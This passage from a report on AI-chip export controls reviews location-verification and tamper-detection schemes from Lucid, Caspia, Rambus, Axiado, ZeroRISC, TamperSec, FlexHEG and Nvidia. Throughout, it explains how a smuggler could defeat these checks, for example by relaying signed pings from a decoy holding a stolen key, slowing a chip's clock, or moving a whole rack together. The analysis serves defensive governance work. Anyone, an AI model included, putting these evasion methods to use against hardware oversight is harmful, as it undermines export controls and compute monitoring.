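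However, the signals are not completely independent. The control module both identifies the server and signs the power readings, so an attacker who extracted its key could forge the server's identity and the readings. An owner has at least as much physical access to a plug-in board as to the GPUs whose keys Tee and Happel consider vulnerable. The Assurance Node is another weak point, because it checks whether the evidence matches and is located in the operator's building.

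### Linking the server to a place

None of the components in the institute's servers measures location. The control module gives the server an identity "against which physical location is audited", in Lucid Computing's words. An auditor therefore has to go to the building, confirm that the server with that identity is there, and record the address. The electronic signals can help show whether anything has changed since the visit.

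| Part | What it adds to the location claim | What an auditor must still check on site |
|---|---|---|
| Control module | An identity that a dummy server can't copy | The module is in the right server at the right address |
| GPU attestation | Evidence that the enrolled GPUs are still answering | The GPUs are physically inside that server |
| Power readings | A possible drop in consumption when GPUs leave | The sensor covers the whole server and nothing else |
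| Network card and traffic shaper | A record of unexpected traffic to other sites | No other cable or radio link bypasses them |
| Assurance Node | A dated record in which interruptions are visible | Nobody has altered or replaced the node |

The most serious weakness is that an owner could move everything together. Two servers, their modules and network equipment, and the Assurance Node could fit in one cabinet. If the owner shipped the cabinet to another country and switched it back on, the parts would still be consistent with one another. The receipts would show an interruption of days or weeks, but the owner could blame maintenance or a power failure. Somebody outside the building would have to notice the interruption and either send an inspector or check the location by another method.

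Lucid's landmark network could provide that outside check by timing signed replies from the servers. Any delay the traffic shaper adds would make the servers look farther away than they are. The GPUs themselves would have to sign the replies, or the check would locate only the control module.

Removing a single GPU is harder to detect than moving the whole cabinet. One GPU is 12.5 percent of an eight-GPU server's computing capacity, only slightly more than the 10 percent error that Lucid allows in its power estimates. The loss might show up on a fully loaded server, but on a lightly loaded one the other seven GPUs could do all the declared work. A missing attestation is better evidence, since a GPU that has left the server should stop responding. However, an owner could try to forward attestation requests to the GPU's new location, and the traffic might be too small to exceed any threshold.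 Timing the GPU's own signed reply would reveal the forwarding if it involved a long detour.

Lucid has a second site where researchers can study the checks that people must carry out. Its *Lab Access Program* offers qualified researchers free use of a cabinet in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they agree to publish their findings. They can follow cable paths, test monitoring equipment and see how access controls and maintenance periods work. The site has no network for large training jobs, and Lucid does not guarantee that it will have any GPUs. It is therefore suitable for testing an inspector's routine, but not for learning what a large AI job looks like in power or network data.

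### The red team and its targets

The test in Europe should last 18 months. Lucid builds the system and fixes its faults, while the host institute directs an independent red team of security specialists who attack the system. The institute writes the test plan, and Lucid does not see it in advance. Before testing starts, both sides agree on publication rules that require them to publish negative results too.

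This is a stricter test than the 2025 H100 demonstration, which included no reported attack. The red team will try to substitute firmware, forge attestations, falsify power readings, hide network traffic and overload the system. It will also try to tamper with the hardware and look for side channels, which are signals such as timing or power use that leak information. Because the team works for the institute that has the servers, it has much the same access to the hardware as a dishonest owner would.

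But the institute directing the attacks also hosts the equipment and depends on the same servers for live work, so it may be reluctant to let the team try anything that could destroy them. A smuggler who has already decided to take a server apart would not have that concern.

Lucid set its targets before testing:

- The error in estimating computing from power must be no more than 10 percent against H100 benchmarks.
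- The system must detect an unauthorised change in the GPUs' location.
- It must detect network traffic above approved thresholds.
- Lucid must fix every vulnerability found during the test that security specialists would rate "high" or "critical".

Only the power target has a number that an outsider could check directly. The location target, as worded, sets no minimum distance or time limit. Noticing within a minute that a GPU has left its server is much more useful than noticing a month later, when the GPU could be in another country. The repair target depends on how hard the team looks, since a weak team might find nothing serious for Lucid to fix. The published test plan will therefore matter almost as much as the result.

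Lucid Computing's account describes a project that is just beginning and contains no results. The account is undated, but even if the 18 months began in January 2026, they would run until mid-2027. For now, the installation is evidence of a detailed design and a host willing to test it, but how well the system detects a moved GPU is still unknown.

Lucid justifies the emphasis on attack by citing Amodo's *Verification SitRep*, a review of progress in verifying how people use AI hardware. The review places adversarial testing among the least developed parts of the field. It also gives a "not on track" rating to physical security, audits, and methods of checking that technicians have correctly installed network taps, the devices that copy traffic for inspection. Those ratings matter for exports because Lucid's location claim depends on an audit and on correctly installed equipment.

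The institute may later host tests of recomputation, in which a trusted computer repeats a sample of the declared work and compares the answers. Amodo's review found good progress on the algorithms but no red-team testing. Recomputation could expose an operator who lies about a job, but it would do little to verify a location claim, since the same job gives the same answer in Malaysia and in China.

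### From 16 GPUs to 100,000

By the end of the project, Lucid plans to have a working 16-GPU demonstrator and prototypes of the control module and network card. It also intends to publish an open-source design, formats for the job lists and receipts, the red team's methods, and instructions for installing the equipment and checking the installation. Even if the test succeeds, the design would need further development before exporters could get a finished module. Companies that already make security chips and control boards for servers could use the open design to build compatible versions.

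Lucid Computing calls scaling from two servers to 100,000 accelerators, or AI chips, "unsolved". It considers the hardest parts to be the number of devices in the network path and making sure that each is properly installed. At eight GPUs per server, 100,000 GPUs would need 12,500 control modules. The number of network cards could be much higher, because large training clusters often give every GPU its own connection. If one technician took only an hour to fit and inspect each server, the job would take 12,500 hours, or about six years of full-time work. A large team could manage that, but the buyer would have to let the team in and take servers offline while it worked.

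Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that smugglers move anywhere from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 at a time. A shipment of 10,000 would fill 1,250 eight-GPU servers, while Lucid is testing its module on two servers.

Lucid acknowledges other limits. Its design can reduce and measure side-channel leaks but can't eliminate them, and the company says the design is not ready to enforce a treaty. It also can't verify anything about undeclared computers that lack the equipment. Nexithon Technologies likewise notes that Lucid's registry can't find a secret cluster that never joined it.

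That last limit is less serious for export control than for a treaty. A treaty inspector may not know how many chips a country has, but an exporter has a list of the servers it sold. If the exporter fits and enrols the module before shipment, a server that never reports can be identified from that list, and someone can ask the buyer about it. Servers already abroad are harder to cover. They can be retrofitted without waiting for Nvidia to design a new chip, but only if their owners let technicians install the module.

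## Caspia, Axiado, ZeroRISC and Rambus: security built into chips and boards

Lucid is designing its control module from scratch, but several hardware-security firms already sell parts with similar functions. Axiado makes control boards for the same type of slot, ZeroRISC offers a root-of-trust chip, and Rambus licenses security circuits to companies that design processors. Caspia Technologies sells software that finds security flaws in chip designs. None of the four lists location tracking as a product. But a co-founder of Caspia and a director at Rambus each outlined a way to do it in *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, an October 2025 article in Semiconductor Engineering.

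### Caspia's neighbour check

Mark Tehranipoor, a University of Florida professor who co-founded Caspia, said the company has a "watermarking" technology in which systems keep pinging their neighbours. If someone takes one system away, the others stop getting its replies. "You don't know exactly where they are, but you know they're together," Tehranipoor told Semiconductor Engineering.

Tehranipoor did not describe the messages in detail. In a simple version, a rack might hold eight servers, each with its own key. Once a minute, every server would send a fresh random number to each of the other seven and log the signed replies, for a total of 8 × 7 = 56 replies per round. The exporter would collect the logs over the internet.

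| Event | Replies per round | What the exporter can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 56 | All eight servers are together |
| Someone removes one server | 42 | Which server is missing, but not where it went |
| A technician switches one server off for repair | 42 | The same as for a removal |
| Four servers go to another site | 24 | The group has split, but not which half moved |
| The whole rack goes to another country | 56 after the restart | All eight servers are together |

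An owner could try to hide the removal of a server by connecting it to its old neighbours over the internet. A time limit on replies would prevent this over long distances, because messages between servers in the same rack travel only a few metres, so replies can arrive sooner.

Moving the whole rack leaves only a gap in the logs, as moving Lucid's cabinet would. If the servers go to China before anyone installs them, there isn't even a gap, because eight servers that first start up in Shenzhen will form a normal neighbourhood there. Tehranipoor answers that a smuggler would have to move the entire neighbourhood. That is a serious obstacle for a data centre with a thousand servers, but not for one rack.

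Researchers have published detailed protocols of this kind for small networked devices, such as those in industrial control systems, to catch attackers who take a device offline to extract its key. *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (2020) describes an early scheme in which each device regularly sends a "heartbeat" message to every other device, and a verifier searches the logs for missing devices. The number of messages grows with the square of the number of devices. For 12,500 servers, enough to hold 100,000 GPUs, it would be about 156 million per round. A single lost message can also make a healthy network look compromised.

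*Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* (Kohnhäuser, Gabmeyer and colleagues, 2017) presents a protocol that reduced the traffic to roughly one message per device. A leader device issues a new secret in each period, and the devices pass it from neighbour to neighbour. A device must prove that it has the previous secret to receive the new one. If it misses a period, it can't obtain any later secret, and the rest of the network shuts it out.

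This rule would also exclude a server that was off for repair. Somebody would then have to re-enrol it, and a customer who could do that without the exporter could also enrol a substitute. The protocol can identify the compromised devices only if they make up less than half of the network. It also needs at least one device that the attacker has not physically compromised, and there would be none if a smuggler took all eight servers.

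One remedy is to keep a trusted device at a known location near the GPUs. Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who co-sponsored the House version of the Chip Security Act, describes such a device, a "sentry module", in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*. The module sends challenges to nearby GPUs. If a GPU returns a signed reply within 10 microseconds, including the time it takes to sign, it can be at most 1.5 km (just under a mile) away. Someone also has to make sure that the owner doesn't move the module along with the servers.

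Tehranipoor spoke of the watermarking as something Caspia already has, but descriptions of the company's products don't mention it. SemiWiki lists design-checking tools, ready-made security circuits, physical assurance methods and training. Caspia's main product, CODAx, checks the code that defines a chip's circuits for security weaknesses before the chip is made. The neighbour check has no public price, specification or test result for an exporter to assess.

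### Rambus: a location check at start-up

Scott Best, senior director of silicon security at Rambus, proposes adding network timing to the checks a chip makes when it starts. The chip would time the landmarks' responses itself, as in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, whereas GeoComply's scheme has the landmarks do the timing.

The chip must therefore check that the landmarks are genuine. In Best's example, a chip measures its delay to three Google servers. The owner of a private data centre could set up computers that answer at Google's addresses, and the chip would then measure perhaps 5 ms wherever it was.

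Best proposes that the security processor, a small protected computer inside the larger chip, authenticate the landmarks and time their answers during start-up. To do this, the processor needs its own networking software, which Best says Rambus's processors can run. He expects only coarse results, enough to distinguish North America from north-east Asia "to a limited degree".

Start-up is a sensible time for the check because an owner normally has to unplug a server to move it. It is harder to decide what should happen when the check fails. If the failure stops the chip from starting, a broken cable or a landmark failure could keep an honest customer's whole cluster offline. Blocking start-up would also turn location verification into geofencing, and Tao Burga warned in the same article that a remote way to disable chips could create new security vulnerabilities. If the chip starts and only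 records the failure, someone outside has to obtain the record and act on it.

Timing on the chip is also vulnerable because the owner controls the board around it. If the chip used a clock on the board, the owner could slow that clock to a seventh of its normal speed, and the chip would measure a 35 ms delay as 5 ms. The chip would need a protected clock, which Kohnhäuser and colleagues also require for their devices.

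Rambus licenses circuit designs that store keys and check firmware. These provide the identity and boot checks needed to track chips and detect tampering, but the company's catalogue, *Root of Trust and Root of Security IP*, lists no location product. Chipmakers must build the circuits into their processors before manufacture, so Rambus can't help with exported chips that lack them.

In the Rambus circuit family that covers data centres, four of the eight versions resist physical attacks such as fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs the chip, for instance with a brief change in voltage, to make it skip a check. An exporter would want one of those four, since the customer who owns the chip may be the one attacking it.

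In September 2026, Rambus announced a product that works with Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for GPUs and other data-centre chips. Design & Reuse's *Rambus Enhances Enterprise-Grade Security for Data Center and AI SoCs* describes it as ready for production, with added protection against fault injection. Four months earlier, Caspia Technologies (2026) had reported 10 critical and more than 50 high-priority findings in Caliptra's design, including some that could make fault injection easier. Caspia sells the tool that produced these findings and has published details of only one type of finding. The Rambus announcement does not mention the findings, so it is unclear how many the added protection covers.

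### Axiado and ZeroRISC: identity without location

Among the four firms, Axiado's product is the closest to a board that an exporter could install. Its AX3005 chip combines the baseboard management controller, the root of trust and a Trusted Platform Module, a component that stores keys and records which software a machine has started. Separate chips have usually handled these functions, as Byrne noted about an earlier model in *Axiado Rethinks Server Security, Control*.

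Axiado sells its chip alone or on DC-SCM boards for ordinary servers and Nvidia-based systems. According to Axiado's *Autonomous Security and Management, Built into Silicon*, the boards check firmware and identity at start-up, then watch for attacks and unusual behaviour while the server runs. The chip also has anti-tamper hardware, but Axiado lists no location function.

These boards are further along than Lucid's prototype. Axiado's *Demonstrations Highlight AI Agents Embedded in Silicon* said in October 2025 that an earlier chip and two boards were already shipping to server makers and large cloud companies. A year later, Axiado and Arm agreed to put Axiado's boards into Arm's AGI server platform, according to ServerNews' *Модули безопасности Axiado войдут в состав серверной платформы Arm AGI* (2026).

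Axiado also has far more money than Lucid. It raised $60 million in December 2024, according to its law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2024), and Axiado (2025) announced another round of more than $100 million a year later. It plans to spend the new money on sales, support and its next generation of products. Axiado markets its technology partly as a way to cut energy bills, and estimates savings of up to $20,000 per rack per year. Customers may therefore have a reason to buy the boards even if no law requires tracking.

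To support a location claim, an Axiado board would need firmware that quickly signs a reply to a landmark's challenge with the board's own key. Data centres often keep their management networks separate from the internet, so the customer would have to open a route from the board to the landmarks. Someone would have to run the landmarks and keep a list of where each board should be. The GPUs would also have to sign replies, as with Lucid's module.

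ZeroRISC would need the same additions. Its chip is a root of trust, not a complete management controller, so another processor would also have to relay its messages to a landmark. Dominic Rizzo founded the company in 2023 after starting OpenTitan, the open-source design the chip is based on. lowRISC's *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC* says that the current OpenTitan chip design is in mass production and that work on its successor will continue into 2027.

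ZeroRISC combines its chip with an operating system and online management tools. The company raised $5 million in October 2023, and SiliconANGLE's *ZeroRISC raises $10M to expand open-source silicon security platform* (2025) reported a second round in June 2025. The tools check whether anyone has altered a device's software as it moves through the supply chain. The check doesn't show where the device is, since a server can pass it in any country.

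ZeroRISC's system lets a device's owner control its security rules without depending on the manufacturer. Most buyers would welcome that, but it could be a problem for export control, because an owner who could change the rules on an exported server could also switch off its location checks. The exporter would need to keep control of at least the location-check rule after the sale.

Exporters could also check a server's location when it passes to a new owner. Infineon, a German chipmaker, puts a key into each device at the factory, and the buyer must get a certificate online before taking control of the device's root of trust. An exporter could withhold a similar certificate until the server had responded to a nearby landmark. This would catch servers that went straight to China, which a neighbour check would miss.

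### Which cost objections apply to AI servers

Engineers at two other chip companies gave Semiconductor Engineering reasons to doubt that location tracking is practical. Mike Borza of Synopsys, which makes chip-design software and circuits, expects "huge costs". He was thinking mainly of devices that find their position by radio. These would need extra hardware and a lot of software, drain their batteries faster and depend on an up-to-date map of Wi-Fi hotspots and other transmitters.

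Most of this doesn't apply to an AI server, which has mains power and a wired network connection. Axiado's chip uses less than 5 watts, while a server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts. Ping-based location verification needs landmark servers but no map of Wi-Fi hotspots. Someone still has to write the firmware for each type of board and keep fixing its security flaws.

Erik Wood of Infineon objects to the cost per chip. In 2020, Wood studied what it would take to build location tracking into the company's microcontrollers, the small processors found in cars and appliances. Doing the final programming and testing in isolated secure rooms at a subcontractor's plant would have raised the price of a $2 microcontroller to $5, partly because the rooms cost more to use and Infineon would have had to guarantee a minimum quantity and keep the rooms fully occupied. Infineon decided to rely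 on the factory key instead.

An extra $3 per part is trivial for an AI server, though prohibitive for a $2 part. The servers in the California smuggling case cost about $280,000 each, so an extra $3 for each of eight GPUs and a control board would add $27, or about 0.01 percent. Secure rooms might cost more per part at the smaller volumes of AI hardware, but even $300 per part would add only about 1 percent.

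Borza's other objection is that people who want to keep using their devices can easily defeat the tracking. A high server price strengthens this objection, because it makes an attack more worthwhile. An attacker also doesn't always need to take a working server offline. Maarten Bron of Keysight, a test-equipment company, pointed out that someone who extracted the identifying keys from a retired chip could in theory use them to impersonate a CPU or GPU. An exporter would therefore have to cancel a server's keys when the server is retired.

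The difficulty of extracting a key depends on the chip. Kohnhäuser and colleagues say a physical attack takes from hours to weeks in a specialised laboratory. The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC announced in *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* that it is taking on the task of attacking OpenTitan hardware, so there may soon be independent evidence of how difficult that is.

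## Tamper detection: sealed enclosures and GPU fingerprints

Ping-based location verification locates whatever signs the reply, so it works only while the key stays inside the exported chip.

Suppose a smuggler moves a GPU from Singapore to Shenzhen and leaves a small computer with a copy of the GPU's signing key in Singapore. A landmark server there sends a fresh challenge, and the small computer signs it within 4 ms. The signature is valid and the timing is correct, so the exporter's records show the GPU in or near Singapore. Extra landmarks wouldn't help, because they would all be timing the same small computer. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call protecting this key the main security issue for on-chip location checks.

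Tee and Happel cite a 2025 Nvidia white paper to show that the company did not design its GPUs' confidential computing to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access, such as the owner of an exported server.

Each GPU has its own key, so a smuggler would have to steal a separate key for every GPU. The servers in the Californian smuggling case cost about $35,000 per GPU. A $1,000 attack on each key would add about 3 percent to that cost, while a $50,000 attack would more than double it. Protection can therefore deter smugglers without being unbreakable, as long as each key is expensive to steal.

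### Evidence, detection and response

Banks and other companies keep important cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, whose makers have long had to plan for physical attacks. The modules' protection comes in three levels, which differ in what happens when someone opens the case.

Tamper-evident hardware shows afterwards that someone has opened it. The nShield Edge, a small security module, has a seal on the outside of its case and a layer of epoxy over the electronics inside, according to Entrust's *Physical Security*. The epoxy provides tamper resistance by making an attack harder. It could also show evidence of an attack, but the sealed case hides it from inspectors. A seal on an exported server would be cheap, but the exporter would not learn of tampering until someone visited to check it.

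Microchip's *Tamper Detection* defines tamper detection as sensing an attempt while it is in progress. The nShield Connect has switches that protect its removable lid, and it alerts its operator to tampering. Entrust's *Physical security of the nShield Connect* also describes baffles behind the air vents that stop anyone from pushing objects through. The operator can turn the detection on or off, so on an exported server the exporter would have to control that setting.

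Tamper-responding hardware responds automatically when it detects tampering, usually by erasing its keys. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reports that four devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines, have the highest physical-security rating under FIPS 140, the US government standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers broke an older IBM model.

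In November 2026, AMD introduced a version of this protection for single chips. According to Sugue (2026), in *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*, AMD bonds a layer of sensors to the back of some Versal processors, and these processors will not start if someone removes or tampers with the layer. Versal processors are reprogrammable chips for customers such as defence and finance companies, not the data-centre GPUs that smugglers want, but the launch shows that a large chipmaker can build tamper response into a commercial product.

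Erasing the key is enough to prevent the trick with the small computer in Singapore, because the smuggler would have nothing to copy. The GPU in Shenzhen could still run AI models, but no machine could answer the landmarks for it, so the exporter would know to investigate.

### TamperSec and the plan for AI chip enclosures

An unsigned and undated plan, *AI Chip Enclosures*, proposed a for-profit startup to make tamper protection for AI chips. It compared the product to seismometers, which could detect underground nuclear tests and so made it possible to agree on a full test ban in 1996. It said that countries that wanted to limit AI computing lacked an equivalent instrument, which the startup would build.

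The plan called for a layer wrapped around the chip, containing a physically unclonable function (PUF). A PUF uses tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce. The device measures these differences and derives its secret key from them, so damaging the layer changes the measurements and the device can no longer produce the key. According to the plan, no attacker could "penetrate, remove, or reproduce" the layer without detection. The plan included a request to readers for advice, money and staff, but no design or test results.

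The plan names no founder or company. TamperSec, a startup founded by Jonathan Happel, matches it closely, but that does not prove Happel wrote it. TamperSec develops enclosures for AI hardware and says they prevent changes as small as a few nanometres to a chip. In an undated recruitment notice, it sought an electronic engineer to design and prototype the sensor layers, an embedded-systems engineer to write the firmware, and a business manager to find early adopters and set up pilot projects. These openings suggest that the company still had to finish its product and find its first customers.

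Some of TamperSec's money came from philanthropists worried about AI risk. In late 2024, a grant round recommended giving it $461,000, with $376,000 to come from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the rest from Blake Borgeson. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) says some of the recommended grants might not go ahead. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* later offered $2 million to $10 million for work that included secure enclosures and attempts to break them.

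In April 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* listed new work by Happel on tamper-proof enclosures among "proposed solutions". None of these documents describes a finished enclosure, a paying customer or an independent attack test. TamperSec's product is best treated as still in development, further from sale than Axiado's boards and without a test site like the one Lucid has arranged for its module.

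Sealed enclosures may have a larger market in protecting AI models than in export control. TamperSec also promises to prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for AI chips that protect models even when someone physically attacks the hardware. This problem is easier than export control because an AI company that bought an enclosure to protect its models would want it to work, while an exporter's customer may be the attacker.

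### FlexHEG: a second processor inside the enclosure

The 2024 grant round supported work on a larger design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), which David Dalrymple originally proposed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which Dalrymple co-wrote for the British research agency ARIA, describes a sealed enclosure containing the AI chip, its memory and a "guarantee processor". All data entering or leaving the chip passes through this second processor, which can check what the chip is doing and sign statements about it, which could include its approximate location. The design is meant for treaties between rival states, but its designers expect US export controls to drive some of the early development.

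The protection against tampering works in several steps:

1. A mesh of fine conductors surrounds the chips, and a circuit continuously measures its electrical properties.
2. If someone cuts or drills through the mesh, the measurements change.
3. A response circuit erases the secrets in both chips, including the key that signs location replies.
4. If the designers have chosen this option, the circuit also blows a large number of microscopic fuses in the AI chip, which disables it permanently.

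Exported hardware may spend weeks in boxes before anyone plugs it in, so its sensors need a battery to keep working without server power. A physical unclonable function (PUF) in the enclosure wall would need no battery, but it might take seconds to work out its key, which is too slow to stop some attacks. Active sensors can respond in milliseconds, so a designer might combine the two.

Another way to sense a breach is to broadcast radio waves inside the enclosure and measure how they reflect, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes. An opening or an inserted object would alter the reflections. In tests of whether a prototype can detect intrusions, researchers have so far used only metal probes.

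For exporters, the optional fourth step, disabling the chip, is the most contentious. If the circuit only erases the key, a smuggler who doesn't mind failing the location checks still gets a working GPU. Disabling the chip removes the reason to smuggle it. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (Sencan, 2025) argues that physical destruction gives a stronger guarantee than erasing data. The conference talk presented a demonstration with a detonator inside a GPU's heatsink. Few data centres would accept explosives in their racks, and customs officers might also object.

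A chip that can disable itself also brings back the worry that someone could switch it off remotely. The FlexHEG design keeps the tamper circuits separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger them remotely. But it also allows a rule that the guarantee processor will block the AI chip unless a firmware update is installed about every three months. Whoever signs the updates could then stop the chip by withholding one. Requiring several parties to approve each update would prevent any one of them from imposing new rules, but if one party could veto an update, it could still stop the chip that way.

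### Heat and repairs

Security modules produce far less heat than AI chips. An Nvidia B200 can give off 1,200 watts, so an enclosure around eight of them would have to remove 9.6 kilowatts without leaving an opening for an attacker. Fast data connections also have to cross the enclosure wall, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out.

The protective layer could go between the chip and its cooler, but it would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. If the cooler is inside the enclosure, air could pass through a metal foam that blocks any straight path to the chip. In a liquid-cooled server, the coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall. The inner loop would add parts that can leak or fail where technicians can't reach them.

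Repairs are a reason to keep enclosures small. Nobody should open an enclosure after the maker has closed it, but the more GPUs it contains, the sooner one of them will need attention. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of GPUs need a repair each year and that they fail independently:

| What the enclosure surrounds | GPUs inside | Chance that at least one needs repair within a year |
|---|---|---|
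| One GPU | 1 | 5% |
| One server | 8 | 34% |
| One NVL72 rack | 72 | 98% |

Large enclosures have other advantages. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, they should be quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip. The maker could also include spare GPUs so that the system keeps working after a few failures, much as solid-state drives include spare memory. But spare GPUs are expensive, and an attacker who breached a single rack enclosure would reach all 72 GPUs. An enclosure around one GPU avoids both problems, but it needs much more help from the chip's designer.

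### False alarms

No false-alarm rate is available for an enclosure around a working AI chip. Besides the mesh, a well-protected enclosure may have sensors for temperature, how fast it changes, voltage, radiation and laser light, and ordinary use or shipping could set them off. A GPU that goes from idle to full load heats up quickly and draws much more current, and a server in transit gets cold and shakes. TamperSec sought an engineer whose job would include testing its designs under heat and electromagnetic interference.

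Even a low false-alarm rate would matter in a large fleet. If one enclosure in a thousand gave a false alarm each year, 12,500 eight-GPU servers with one enclosure each would have about 12 or 13 a year. If an alarm only erased the keys, someone would have to inspect those servers and enrol them again. If it destroyed the GPUs, the loss would be about $3.5 million a year at the Californian prices, and customers would want to know who would cover it.

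An exporter therefore has good reason to choose erasure over destruction and to rely on regular check-ins. Each chip could frequently send a signed "all OK" message, and the exporter would investigate any chip that missed one. The exporter couldn't tell a failed battery from a break-in until someone visited.

### How strong an enclosure is, and who made it

According to the public literature, the best enclosures are very difficult to defeat. *Technical Options* judges that a nation-state could probably do so, but that the resources needed for each additional device are hard to estimate. Those resources matter most for smuggling, because a laboratory that needs months to open one enclosure might be no use to a smuggler with 10,000 GPUs. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* found only limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice.

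Both sides must also trust the company that made the enclosure. An exporter needs to know that the maker kept no copies of the keys and that no employee has sold a way around the sensors. A foreign buyer needs to know that the enclosure does not contain a hidden radio or an off switch. The buyer can't look inside to check, because opening the enclosure triggers the alarm.

The FlexHEG designers want to publish the whole design, monitor production and let experts from each side take apart a random sample of enclosures. If 1 percent of enclosures had a hidden alteration, examining 300 would give about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Taking an enclosure apart ruins it, so the examiners should choose their sample before anyone installs the GPUs. Publishing the design goes against normal industry practice. IBM and Private Machines reveal little about their tamper protection, because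 secrecy makes an attack harder to plan.

A simpler enclosure could be ready sooner. *Technical Options* estimates that adapting existing seals, locks and cameras to AI chips would take 2 to 10 person-years and could give usable results within one to three years. Attackers have reportedly defeated some Cold War seals, but defeating seals across much of a data centre undetected would be difficult. The complete FlexHEG system would cost an estimated $10 million to $100 million to develop, compared with the $4.1 million total for the 2024 grant round.

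### Identifying a GPU by its quirks

Happel also worked with Wayne Tee of the Pivotal Research fellowship to test whether small manufacturing differences, rather than a stored key, can identify a GPU. They presented the study at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul.

A GPU contains many processing units that work in parallel, and the program makes them race to update a shared counter. In each round, chosen units read the counter and add one to it. The number each unit reads depends on when it got there, and the order varies slightly from one GPU to another because no two chips are physically identical. After many rounds, the recorded numbers form the GPU's fingerprint.

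If a GPU had only one fingerprint, its owner could save it and replay it from any computer. The program therefore starts from a number called a seed, which determines which units take part and how long each one waits. Before selling a GPU, the exporter would record its fingerprints for many secret seeds. Later, a landmark server would send one of those seeds, time the reply and compare the fingerprint with the record.

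Tee and Happel ran the program ten times with each of two seeds on each of 24 rented Nvidia H200 GPUs, for 480 runs. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs as the exporter's record and tried to match the other two to the right GPU. A single run matched correctly 98.8 percent of the time. When they took the better match from a pair of runs, accuracy rose to 100 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 98.5 to 100 percent. In a separate test on eight GPUs with 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

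These are good results for a small group of GPUs whose owners weren't trying to cheat. But at the lower end of the confidence interval, 1.5 percent of checks would fail, or 1,500 errors each time an exporter checked 100,000 GPUs. A larger population also contains more GPUs that might resemble one another. Tee and Happel expect exporters would need to record more fingerprints per GPU to keep accuracy high.

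The test was also easier than an export check because the program only had to choose the closest match among 24 known GPUs. An exporter would also have to reject a substitute GPU that was not in the records, which would require a limit on how much two fingerprints from the same chip can differ. That limit could be hard to set because repeated runs on one GPU occasionally differed a lot.

Heat and ageing could make a GPU's readings differ more from its recorded fingerprint. Tee and Happel did not test whether a fingerprint stays the same at other temperatures, after shipping, after a restart or over a GPU's working life. They suggest recording fingerprints under a range of conditions or correcting for predictable changes. Until someone tries this, an exporter couldn't tell whether a mismatch in the third year meant that the GPU had been replaced or that age and heat had changed its fingerprint.

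### Timing a slow fingerprint

The program's long run time is a more immediate problem for location checks. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while the cut-off for showing that a server near the Singapore landmark is outside China is about 13 ms. If an owner made the program run 1 percent faster, the reply would arrive 29 ms sooner. That is more than the roughly 26 ms a signal needs to travel from Singapore to Shenzhen and back through fibre, so the owner could move the GPU to Shenzhen without the reply arriving late.

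Natural variation in the run time would cause a similar problem, and the study gives no figure for it. Using the key for fast pings and the fingerprint for occasional identity checks wouldn't solve this, because someone in Singapore with a stolen key could still answer the pings. The method therefore needs a much faster program or one whose run time nobody can shorten.

Fingerprinting also fails if an attacker can predict a GPU's fingerprint with a simulation. Nvidia does not publish enough about its chips' inner workings, so Tee and Happel developed their program by trial and error and can't yet show that such a simulation is impossible. They propose keeping several fingerprinting programs in reserve, so that an attacker who defeated one would not know what the next challenge would require.

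Preparation would take time too, because each check uses up a seed. Daily checks for five years would need about 1,825 seeds. If the exporter recorded each one eight times, as in the experiment, every GPU would have to run the program for nearly 12 hours before sale. Manufacturers could do this for many GPUs at once, and the method needs no new hardware. But a fingerprint identifies only the GPU, so the exporter would still need seals or sensors to tell whether someone had opened the server around it.

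## Nvidia Fleet Intelligence: tracking supplied by the chipmaker

Nvidia controls the keys and firmware inside its GPUs, so outside vendors have to either work with the company or use methods that don't need its cooperation. Nvidia now also has its own free tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, which it says already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that neoclouds outside the United States will have to use it.

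### From a denial to a requirement

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. According to the later indictment in the Supermicro case, servers worth at least $510 million went to China over a few weeks that April and May.

By August 2025, China's regulator had just summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors, and some American policymakers wanted kill switches in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). This statement did not rule out location verification, because a tool that only reports a location can't turn a chip off, and software that customers install themselves is not a secret backdoor.

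Nvidia was already building a tool to verify the location of its chips. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported in December that the company had privately demonstrated the tool, an optional software update. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it was developing software to monitor the health, integrity and inventory of GPU fleets, but did not confirm that the software would locate them. In a blog post days later, Nvidia called the service "opt-in" and repeated that its GPUs have no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

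Nvidia released Fleet Intelligence to all its data-centre customers in May 2026. In the launch post, Nvidia presented it as a maintenance tool for finding overheated, faulty or idle GPUs and did not mention export controls.

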